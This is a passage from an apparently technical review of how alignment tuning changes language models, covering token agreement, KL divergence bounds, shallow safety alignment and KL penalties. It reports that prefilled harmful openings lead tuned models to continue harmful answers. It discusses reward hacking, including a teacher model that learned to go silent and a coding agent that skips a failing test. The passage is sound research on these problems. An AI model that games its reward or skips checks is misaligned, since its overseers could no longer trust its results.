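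Much of any answer consists of tokens that almost any competent model would predict, such as the second half of a name or the closing bracket of a formula. Requests that call for many such tokens will raise the agreement figure, whatever the tuning did. *Sparse but Critical* likewise found that numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions were common where divergence was low.

The same tuned model can look close to its base model on one set of requests and less close on another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The tuned model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 on mathematics problems but 0.019 on a test of following instructions. Lin and colleagues' average covers 800 ordinary and 200 harmful requests, so it does not show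 how closely the models agree on the harmful requests alone, which is what a safety claim depends on.

The last choice is how to format the prompt for each model. A tuned model is trained on prompts in a particular format, the chat template, which marks where the user's request ends and the answer begins. A base model has no such format. Lin and colleagues used the official template for the tuned model and a simple layout with the headings "Query" and "Answer" for the base model. They mention this in an appendix, where they describe the account in the main text as simplified.

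The two inputs differed in content as well as layout. Only the tuned Llama 2 received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, which told it to be helpful but safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from this instruction, particularly for words of refusal and warning. The URIAL results make this plausible, since similar instructions had a large effect on what base models wrote. The 77.7% may thus understate how much the two models would agree if given the same instructions. Running each model both with and without the system prompt would show whether it does.

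The "Answer" heading in the base model's prompt indicates that an answer comes next, which a bare question would not. That probably raised the agreement, especially in the first few tokens.

### From measurement to method: Nudging

Fei and colleagues also used the link between uncertainty and disagreement to generate text. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next word falls below a threshold. A much smaller tuned model then supplies that word, and the base model continues. For Llama 2 on mathematics, a threshold of 0.5 would catch more than 80% of the shifted positions while selecting only 11% of all positions.

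Across 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, the large base Llama 2 averaged 33.8% alone and the small tuned Llama 2 averaged 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly more than the large tuned model's 56.7%. The Gemma 2 combination averaged 70.3%, below the large tuned model's 74.4%. The small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. GPT-4o also rated the combined models' answers to open-ended and safety-related requests about as highly as the tuned models' answers.

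The results support the view that the large base models already had most of the ability these tests require. Tuning also seems to have had similar effects on models of different sizes, at least in some families. Where the large Llama 2 models disagreed on mathematics, the large tuned model's first choice was among the small tuned model's top three in 82.6% of cases. For OLMo, the figure was only 38.0%.

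The threshold leaves out up to a fifth of the shifted positions. These may be few, but tuning overrode a clear preference there, since the base model was fairly confident and the tuned model still chose a token that the base model ranked below third. *Sparse but Critical* found such changes too, mainly with the training recipe that allows larger departures from the base model. This method would not intervene when a base model confidently starts to comply with a harmful request, which would be an especially important case.

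### Later results on reasoning models

Researchers have since applied the comparison to models trained to reason, and the results depend heavily on the kind of training. The table uses Lin and colleagues' three classes. Its last three rows cover continual pretraining, not alignment tuning.

| Study and training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: alignment tuning | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
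| *The Imitation Game*: supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game*: reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| *ADEPT*: continual pretraining, the paper's own method | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| *ADEPT*: full pretraining, first comparison | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| *ADEPT*: full pretraining, second comparison | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning did. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern with KL divergence. Using the same mathematics questions, they trained one copy of their base model by reinforcement learning and others on worked solutions written by a larger model. On mathematics problems, the divergence from the base model was 0.372 for one of the supervised copies and 0.084 for the reinforcement-learning copy. On the instruction-following test, the figures were 0.283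 and 0.019. A token's rank changed by an average of 10.6 places in the supervised copy and 0.98 in the reinforcement-learning copy.

The likely reason is that the supervised copies had to reproduce another model's text, including its habitual phrasing, while reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In Huan and colleagues' logic puzzle example, 390 tokens changed rank in the supervised model's answer and 15 in the reinforcement-learning model's. Many of the 390 were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". But these are counts rather than shares of each answer's tokens, and an answer that restarts so often is presumably much longer.

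In *The Imitation Game*, reinforcement learning changed fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning but improved performance more. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on held-out problems from 41.2% to 44.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 52.2%. In the paper's token comparison, reinforcement learning shifted only 0.2% of positions. Typical shifted words were "requested" and "allowed" for supervised fine-tuning, and "count" and "sum" for reinforcement learning. The starting models include one that had already learned to reason from a stronger model, so the figures do not always measure the full change from a base model.

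Disagreement doesn't keep falling along the answer in all reasoning models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* scored a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers with several 1.5-billion-parameter models. Disagreement with the small base model and the small instruction-tuned model first fell to about 20% of positions, then rose and stayed near 30%. Within sentences, disagreement was highest, at about 40%, in the first few tokens, where words like "Wait" and "Perhaps" tend to appear, and soon dropped to about 15%.

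Training seems to matter more than model size here. The paper also reports the disagreement between the large reasoning model and a small reasoning model, which was low from the beginning.

These plots also depend on how researchers define position. If they average across answers at each token position, only answers with at least 400 tokens contribute to the 400th point, so the mix of requests can change along the curve. *Think Outside the Policy* instead divides each answer into 100 equal parts, because reasoning answers vary so much in length. This keeps every answer in the average, but it treats the first 2 words of a 20-word refusal as the same position as the first 200 words of a 2,000-word proof.

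### The strongest conclusion from agreement alone

In the models tested so far, when the base model is given a request and the tuned model's answer up to some point, it usually ranks the tuned model's next token first and seldom ranks it below third. This is good evidence that much of the content and wording of these answers was available to the base model in that context, but not that the base model would have reached that context by itself.

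Token agreement alone also can't show that tuning added only style. In *ADEPT*, the figures for full pretraining, which was meant to teach new material, fall on either side of Lin and colleagues' 77.7%. If training to add knowledge and training to create an assistant both leave about four-fifths of top-ranked tokens unchanged, we can't tell from the percentage which kind of training took place. Lin and colleagues' case for superficiality therefore depends more on which tokens shifted and what URIAL could reproduce than on how many tokens stayed the same.

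## Calculating what an average can hide

Token agreement gives every position in an answer the same weight, regardless of how much depends on it. In a 300-token answer, Lin and colleagues' 77.7% agreement means that the base and tuned models rank different tokens first at about 67 positions. Their more generous figure, 92.2% of tokens within the base model's top three, still leaves about 23 positions outside it. A harmful request may have only one decision-critical position, where the choice of token largely settles the outcome, such as whether the model refuses, and both percentages could easily be this high even if the models differed there.

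### Four invented cases

Suppose two models receive a harmful request and differ only at the first token. The tuned model begins a refusal with probability 0.99, the base model with probability 0.10. A refusal, once begun, stays a refusal, and any other opening leads to a harmful answer. At the first position, D(tuned‖base) is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.22 nats.

The KL divergence is about 2.22 nats at one position and zero at the other 299, so the mean is about 0.0074 nats. The two models' top tokens agree at 99.7% of positions, yet tuning reduces harmful answers from 90% to 1%.

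Harm can also be rare in both models. Suppose the base model's answer is harmful 1 time in 100 and the tuned model's 1 time in 10,000, and the first token again determines whether the answer is harmful. The total KL divergence is then only about 0.0095 nats, and agreement can be 100%, because both models can rank the same harmless token first. Over 100 million such requests, the base model would give a million harmful answers and the tuned model 10,000. The difference is also hard to see in samples. A run of 300 harmless answers would be only about 20 times as likely from the tuned model as from the base model.

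A change can also be spread thinly over the whole answer. Suppose both models start to comply, but at every position the base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off to refuse, and the tuned model a 1% chance. The base model then completes the harmful answer 74% of the time and the tuned model 5%. The harmful continuation is still the top token everywhere, so agreement along the greedy answer is 100%. (Someone who read that answer would at least notice that it was harmful.)

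The averages can also change a lot when tuning has not made the model any safer. Suppose that at 100 positions the base model prefers one of two synonyms by 9 to 1, and tuning reverses the preference. Agreement drops to 66.7% and the mean KL divergence rises to 0.59 nats, 79 times the figure for the refusal token, but the number of harmful answers stays the same.

### From positions to whole answers

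The chain rule for KL divergence, given earlier from *Sparse but Critical*, connects the per-position figures to whole answers. A whole answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per position. Averaging over answers sampled from the tuned model turns each term into the expected KL divergence at that position. So for answers of equal length, the KL divergence between whole answers is the mean KL divergence per position times the length.

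The total is awkward to optimize because this average runs over the tuned model's own samples. As *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out, adjusting the model also changes the texts that enter the average.

The measured difference also depends on the text used to compare the models. For example, the base and tuned models might both open with "Sure" 1% of the time and differ only after that opening, where the base model gives a harmful answer 99% of the time and the tuned model 1%. Harmful answers then fall from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the total KL divergence is 0.045 nats. But the greedy answer never opens with "Sure", so a comparison along that text shows no difference at any position.

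The data-processing inequality relates the total to an outcome. If someone sorts all possible answers into harmful and harmless, the sorting discards information, so the KL divergence between the two models can only shrink or stay the same. Let a be the tuned model's rate of harmful answers and b the base model's. Then

a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ D(tuned‖base),

where the right-hand side is the divergence between whole answers. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.90, the left-hand side is 2.22 nats, exactly the total in the refusal case. No pair of models could have those two harm rates with a smaller total, so changing that one token is the cheapest way to produce the gap. It alters the balance between refusals and harmful answers but leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone. The "Sure" example costs nearly five times the minimum for its harm rates, because it also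 changes which harmless answers the model gives.

### How small a total would be reassuring

By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under two distributions differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the total KL divergence in nats. To guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point, √(D/2) must be below 0.01, so D must be below 0.0002 nats. Over 300 tokens, that is a mean below about 0.0000007 nats per token. The mean in the refusal case is about 11,000 times larger.

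So a small enough total bounds every behavior at once, including ones nobody thought to test. The bound also applies to average scores. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove that if a reward lies between −R and R, its expected value changes by at most 2R times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. No level of token agreement gives this guarantee, since even 100% agreement is compatible with the fall from 74% to 5%.

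The guarantee weakens as answers get longer. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) combines the chain rule with Pinsker's inequality for a model adapted by adding a fixed correction to its token scores. If the adapted model's divergence from the ideal model stays below a fixed limit at every position, the bound on how much their whole answers can differ grows with the square root of answer length, so it doubles when answers are four times as long.

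Hardly any real comparison would meet the 0.0000007 threshold. Wu and Xu ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same weights but several number formats and different software, and compared the distributions for the first token of its answers to 500 questions. Switching from 32-bit numbers to BF16, a common 16-bit format, produced a mean KL divergence of 0.0008 nats, more than 1,000 times the threshold. First tokens may be less predictable than later ones, so the mean over a whole answer could be lower. Still, if changing the number format alone can push a model past the threshold, the threshold is of little use for comparing a base model with its tuned version.

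A pair of models could meet the threshold and still differ greatly in how often they cause rare harms. If one causes harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in a million, the total divergence need only be about 0.00009 nats, less than half of the 0.0002 allowed. The rates differ by far less than one percentage point, as the threshold guarantees, but one model is a hundred times as likely as the other to do harm.

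### Summaries other than the mean

One remedy is to report the largest divergences separately, using the maximum, an upper quantile or a tail average. An upper quantile such as the 99th percentile is the value that 99% of positions do not exceed. A tail average is the mean over the positions with the largest divergences, such as the top 1%. The table shows these measures for the four invented cases, with all KL figures in nats per position along the tuned model's sampled answers.

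| Case | Harmful answers, base → tuned | Mean | 99th percentile | Average of top 1% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal token | 90% → 1% | 0.0074 | 0 | 0.74 | 2.22 |
| Rare harm | 1% → 0.01% | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.0095 |
| Gradual change | 74% → 5% | 0.0045 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 100 synonyms | no change | 0.59 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

None of these columns reliably separates the synonyms from the changes that matter. The 99th percentile misses the refusal token because one position in 300 is only 0.33% of them. The maximum detects it but is nearly as high for the synonyms and tiny for the gradual change. The maximum also depends on one position, so it tends to rise as researchers examine more text, and that position may be a formatting mark. The tail average is probably the best single choice for finding concentrated changes, though researchers have to decide how large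 the tail is.

For one BF16 version of the model, Wu and Xu measured a total variation distance of 0.07 on average, 0.26 at the 95th percentile and 0.93 at the maximum. So on at least one question, nearly all of the probability moved to different tokens even though the weights were the same. In another BF16 version, the top-ranked token stayed the same on 98.2% of the 500 questions. The nine questions where it changed were all among the 39 where the two leading tokens were almost tied, so it changed on nearly a quarter of those. Wu and Xu recommend setting separate limits for groups of requests that matter, such as safety-related ones.

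*Sparse but Critical* compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model whose training differed in how far one update could raise a token's probability. The version with the stricter limit changed fewer positions, but the upper percentiles of its divergence from the base model were higher. Whether the stricter limit kept the model closer to its base therefore depends on whether closeness is measured by the number of changed positions or by the upper percentiles.

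These figures all describe tokens. Determining whether harm changed requires classifying complete answers as harmful or harmless and comparing the rates of harmful ones, which takes special methods when harm is rare.

### The parallel dispute over KL penalties

Developers face the same problem during training. The reward in RLHF only approximates what people want, so a model that maximizes it may learn behavior that scores well but that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but it can work only if staying close to the reference model's distribution limits behavior.

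There is a favorable way to read the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that, with the penalty's weight set to 1, the best possible model gives an answer x the probability

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the reference model's probability, r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words: training treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Answers that the reference model never gives stay impossible, and two answers with equal reward keep their relative probabilities.

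The formula also applies to the refusal token. If the reward depends only on whether the model refuses, an advantage of about 6.8 for refusals raises them from 10% to 99%, and the optimum changes nothing else. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related argument about reasoning models rewarded when their final answer matches the majority of their own attempts. Under a token-by-token penalty, changing the few tokens of the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the long reasoning before it. This kind of penalty therefore favors sparse changes, so sparsity is weak evidence that a change was unimportant.

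Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that closeness to a base model may constrain an advanced system very little, because the base model only imitates the people we might trust. Pretraining can keep D(trusted‖base) small, and the penalty keeps D(tuned‖base) small, but neither limits D(tuned‖trusted). Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the base model cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A tuned model identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

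Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns some probability to every computable pattern of behavior and more to simple ones. Past data cannot rule out that people would respond to an unprecedented event by switching to a new, simple pattern, including one that earns nearly the maximum reward. The imitator must therefore give that switch some probability, so a tuned model can adopt the new pattern with only a one-time increase in KL divergence. The bound on this increase depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. It does not grow with how long the new behavior lasts, and no amount of training data removes the problem.

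Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight base model. They trained a version of it to play a teacher in written conversations, with the unmodified model as the student. They rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded and capped the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A large share of the divergence came in the first few turns, because the base model also predicts empty messages once a conversation consists of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons.

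A total divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.04 nats per token. But making an event of probability q certain takes only ln(1/q) nats, so 10 nats are enough to turn a behavior with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total rather than per-token divergence. When they lengthened the conversations but kept the limit on total divergence fixed, the mean fell, yet silent turns were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

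They acknowledge that nobody can build the idealized imitator and that current models are too weak to test the theorem directly. The behavior in their experiment, a teacher going silent, is also irritating rather than dangerous. But the experiment does show that behavior can change completely within a modest divergence budget, which is the part of the argument that bears on token averages.

They don't object to KL divergence as the measure either. A limit of 1% on total variation distance would let a model give 1% probability to a disastrous action that the reference model never takes, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence rules that action out. They would instead replace the reference model with an imitator that withholds probability wherever plausible accounts of the trusted people's behavior disagree, and asks for help. There is no practical way to compute this imitator yet.

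Pinsker's inequality also limits how much the probability of an event can change, but not how much damage the event does. Raising the probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 adds about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, whether the event is trivial or catastrophic. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for errors in the reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not vanishingly rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero and be no more useful than before. If the rewards are light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps the average reward close to the reference model's. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so this failure is a possibility rather than an observed problem.

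For systems that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing differences in the situations a system reaches instead of differences in its individual choices. In the paper's simulation of diabetes care, a controller that gave slightly less insulin than the original made similar choices, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The best penalty on choices left the measure of patient health at −73,400, slightly worse than the original controller's −72,600. The best penalty on situations raised it to −47,600.

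The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools. They also prefer chi-squared divergence to KL divergence because it rises much faster when a rare event becomes more likely. If an event's probability rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 10, while the KL divergence is about 0.001 nats.

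*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tried penalizing situations in simple grid environments. It looked for a penalty weight that would rank a truly good policy above both the original safe policy and one that exploited the reward. In many cases no such weight existed, because a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

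In online forum debates about the same issue in language models, one commenter gave the example of a coding agent whose test has failed. The agent writes that it should skip the test, when the original model would have written that it should look at the logs. Everything after that is roughly what the original model would have written following the same words. A change of a few tokens therefore has a large effect on the outcome. The commenter suggested a benchmark for such cases, but admitted that it would be pointless if the failures don't arise this way.

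Another participant was more hopeful and argued that limiting each change in a model's choices makes bizarre solutions less likely, though limiting outcomes would be better. Someone replied that the penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. A third pointed out that if developers train in several stages and measure the penalty only from the previous stage's model, small departures can add up to a large one.

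Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. Training with verifiable rewards often omits it, and Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, broadly agrees with the explanation that an automatic check of the answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Models can stay close to their base without the penalty. One of the two training recipes in *Sparse but Critical* omitted it and still left most positions almost unchanged.

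## Separating harmful requests and early positions

Averaging over mixed requests and all positions can hide a change in refusals. Scoring only harmful requests and reporting each position separately can reveal it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that the base and tuned models' token distributions differed mostly over the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment, in which safety tuning mainly changes the distributions over the few opening tokens needed to begin a refusal.

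### Divergence along harmful answers

The comparison used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The tuned models rarely comply with such instructions, so Qi and colleagues took compliant answers from a separate model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused them. They ran the base and tuned models on these answers and computed D(tuned‖base) at every position. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

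Another experiment tested how much the opening of an answer matters. The tuned Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with openings like these and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama 2 | Harmful answers, Gemma |
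|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With two other openings, the rates of harmful answers were between 2.7% and 16.4%. With no opening supplied, the tuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 0% of cases and the tuned Gemma in 2.1%. So on this test, a few opening words can produce most of the reduction in harmful answers that tuning produced. An apology at the start of a text is usually followed by a refusal, and the base model presumably learned that pattern in pretraining.

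But supplying the opening also determines whether the base model refuses. A model continuing from "I apologize, but I cannot" would probably refuse a request for a cake recipe too. A tuned model has to select which requests get that opening, and this experiment doesn't show how much of that ability came from tuning. Chen and colleagues' results with a new final layer suggest that the base model already had much of the information needed to separate these requests.

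### The best case for the inference

Lin and colleagues also found that the difference between the models shrinks over the course of an answer, but they used the tuned model's own answers as the reference text. When the answer is a refusal, agreement late in the text shows only that both models can finish a refusal. Late agreement in a harmful answer is more informative, because a model tuned to break off such answers would give more probability than the base model to words that begin a refusal or a change of course. Low divergence at these positions means that the tuned model mostly does not give those words more probability.

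Here, agreement between the base and tuned models shows that the tuning is shallow, because Qi and colleagues chose the contexts to test for this. Direct tests support the same conclusion, since tuned models often continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

This conclusion is narrower than the claim that alignment is shallow. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which tuning reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and changes nothing after it. The model then never gives that answer as long as it chooses its own first token. The lack of change after that token matters more if something other than the model often determines the opening, or if sampling often produces an unusual one.

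A small divergence at each position can also add up to a large effect. In the earlier example of a gradual change, a divergence of 0.014 nats per position was enough to cut completed harmful answers from 74% to 5%. On a graph with an early peak of a few nats, that divergence would look like zero. The flat part of such a curve therefore rules out a high chance of recovery at any one position, but not a gradual recovery over a long answer.

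Qi and colleagues also write that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. This is loose, because the chain rule does not apply to text from a third model.

### Harm information and the training objective

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that changing mainly the opening is the optimal solution to the usual training objective, not a failure of training. The argument is mathematical, with no experiments. It assumes a function that gives every complete answer y a harm score, Harm(y), between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

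λ · E[Harm(y)] + D(tuned‖base),

where λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm and D is the KL divergence between whole answers. This is RLHF with a KL penalty, with harm as a negative reward.

After the first t tokens of an answer, the expected harm is

hₜ = E[ Harm(y) | y₁, …, yₜ ],

an average over all the ways the model might continue. Each new token can raise or lower this value, but the average of the new value over all possible next tokens equals the old value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example.

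Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and its first token determines whether the answer is harmful. Expected harm is 0.9 before the first token. After that token, expected harm is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its average is still 0.9.

Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change in expected harm:

Iₜ = E[ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)² ].

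Over all positions, these values add up to the variance of the harm score. In the example the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and all of it comes from the first position. If a base model instead has a 0.1% chance of breaking off at each of 300 positions, the variance is about 0.19, and every position contributes between 0.0005 and 0.0008.

Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the objective, which gives the direction and size of the most effective small change. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum with one term per position:

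Gₜ = E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ].

The second quantity in the covariance is how a small change in the weights would alter the log-probability of the token at position t. The covariance can be large only if the choice of token affects how harmful the answer is likely to be. If all the likely tokens lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, and training to reduce harm does not favor any of them. So if the first k tokens determine the harm score, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

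Young also covers positions where the choice of token matters only a little. The squared length of Gₜ is at most Iₜ times a constant that reflects how sensitive the token distribution is to the weights. When λ is small, it follows that the KL divergence at position t, once training has reached its optimum, is at most about

C · λ² · Iₜ

for some constant C.

This result weakens the inference that tuning changed little because it changed few positions. Under the KL penalty, a change that does not reduce expected harm only worsens the objective. An optimal model may therefore change only a few positions, even if those changes eliminate nearly all the harm that the objective measures.

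The same reasoning explains why the tuned model is unprepared for harmful openings. The objective averages over the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always refuses rarely produces such an opening. Qi and colleagues give the same explanation for RLHF. For supervised fine-tuning, they point out that people who write example answers don't naturally start with harmful advice and then refuse.

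### How well the assumptions hold

The formula for KL divergence assumes weak tuning pressure (a small λ), so it is a poor guide to the size of the change when pressure is strong. Safety tuning often has a large effect. Suppose a base model decides at the first token whether to refuse, and refuses half the time. Raising its refusal rate to 99.99% requires a λ of about 9.2. The leading term of the approximation, ½λ²Iₜ, then gives 10.6 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.69 nats.

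The formula also assumes that each position has its own adjustable parameters. In a real language model, all positions share the same weights, so an update that makes an opening refusal more likely can also change predictions 100 tokens later. In Young's appendix on this case, late divergence can be above zero even beyond the harm horizon, but the changes there are uncorrelated with expected harm. Young predicts that a tuned model may differ from its base model late in a harmful answer without being any more likely to recover, so a high late divergence would not show that the tuning is deep.

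Finally, the claim of zero gradient holds only if the first few tokens determine how harmful the answer is. Qi and colleagues' results suggest this is only roughly true, since the base Llama 2 still gave a harmful answer in 14.4% of cases after "I apologize". If so, later tokens still affect how harmful the answer is, and the gradient there is weak rather than zero. Young's statement that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment" is therefore too strong for real models. The results in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also fit a weak effect better than none, because even its baseline method made unsafe tokens less likely between positions 20 and 100.

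Young also acknowledges that the harm horizon can differ between requests, that a learned reward model can misjudge harm, and that a conversation can spread the decision over several turns.

Even where the assumptions hold, harm information only sets an upper limit on KL divergence, so a position can have low divergence and high harm information. This may happen because the base model's token distribution is already good there, or because training failed to find an improvement. Young therefore overstates the result by summarizing it as "KL tracks harm information".

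A position with low harm information can still be important. If a token choice leads to harm once in 10,000 answers, its harm information is at most about 0.0001. Because the harm score cannot exceed 1, this limit is the same whether the harm is mild or catastrophic. Researchers therefore can't use a low KL divergence to identify positions that are safe to ignore.

### Two other explanations

Young's theory concerns harm, so it does not directly explain why Lin and colleagues saw a similar decline on mostly ordinary requests. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation that could apply to both harmful and ordinary requests. Later tokens are easier to predict, and training changes little on tokens that the base model already predicts well.

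In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it is 0.99 when p is 1% and only 0.01 when p is 99%. Autoregressive consistency is the paper's name for a model's tendency to continue in the direction it has started. The paper proves that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradients from those tokens are at most proportional to √ε. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

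The evidence for this assumption is weaker than the theorem requires. The paper measured the probability the base model gave each next token in refusals and harmful answers to 256 harmful instructions. For both Llama models tested, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off. But the paper describes values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text and claims support only for a "soft" version of the assumption. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient in the example above is still half its maximum, which would make late changes smaller but would not prevent them.

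In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on. They argue that later tokens get weaker gradients because they depend on longer contexts, while changes to early tokens also affect everything that follows. They define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it. Without them, the argument is hard to accept, because current language models compute a separate loss at every position and can draw directly on any earlier token, so a longer context need not weaken the signal.

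Bach and colleagues use the number of "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does, as an indicator of incomplete training. At early positions, they found about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. At later positions, they found about 35 and 25. But successful tuning also produces base-favored tokens, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising some must lower others. If tuning fully stops a model from opening with "Sure", for example, then "Sure" becomes a base-favored token. The count was also highest at the early positions, where tuning had changed the model most. The analysis compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a tuned Llama 3 model, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with tuning.

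Their intervention is more informative. While a tuned Llama 3.1 model was writing, they lowered the score of each token the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerated the changes from tuning. Over the first 20 positions, the KL divergence from the base model normally fell from about 1.8 nats to 0.5, but with the intervention it fell from about 10 to 6. The rate of harmful answers after a short harmful opening dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general tests changed by less than two percentage points, though the score on one test of recognizing toxic text fell by almost five.

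This result counts against the strict version of Young's theory. If tuning's changes after a harmful opening were unrelated to harm, exaggerating them should not have made the model so much safer. The result and the theory can still be compatible if the opening was too short to settle whether the response would be harmful, so that the next few tokens still carried information about harm.

Young's explanation and autoregressive consistency can also both be true, since they concern different training methods. They make different predictions for positions where the outcome is already certain but the wording is not. Training to reduce harm should not directly change the model's output at such a position, whereas supervised fine-tuning will still push the model towards the wording of its examples. Measuring gradients at these positions would show how much each mechanism contributes.

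### Training that reaches later positions

If the training objective and data cause the pattern, changing them should alter it. Qi and colleagues trained the tuned Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time the refusal came at the start, as usual, and half the time it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other behavior.

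At later positions in harmful answers, the new model diverged from the base model much more than the old model did. The rate of harmful answers after 40 tokens of harmful text fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Young proposes a related objective that penalizes the model for giving low probability to tokens that begin a recovery, such as "Sorry", at every position in a harmful text. Beyond the harm horizon, a penalty of strength β adds β to the log-odds of these tokens. A β of 6.9 would raise their combined probability at a position from 0.1% to 50%, with a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats. Recovery at many positions therefore requires a large total KL divergence from the base model on such texts.

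Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may not have to settle on a response in the first few tokens. In *SAVeR2*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with separate rewards for recognizing harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. They report that the KL divergence from the reasoning model before safety training stayed high throughout the output on safety data but low on general data, though they show this in a graph without numerical values. The model before safety training was already tuned, so the comparison doesn't measure the full distance from a base model.

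In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had their models describe the user's intent, then write a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the correct decision at the end of a conversation. To isolate the effect of training, they compared the trained model with an untrained one that had the same instructions. The divergence between the two models was spread over the assessment stage, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and then faded.

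That peak in divergence is hard to interpret. It occurs where a decision would normally appear, but the reference text was the original model's direct reply, which contains no assessment or decision.

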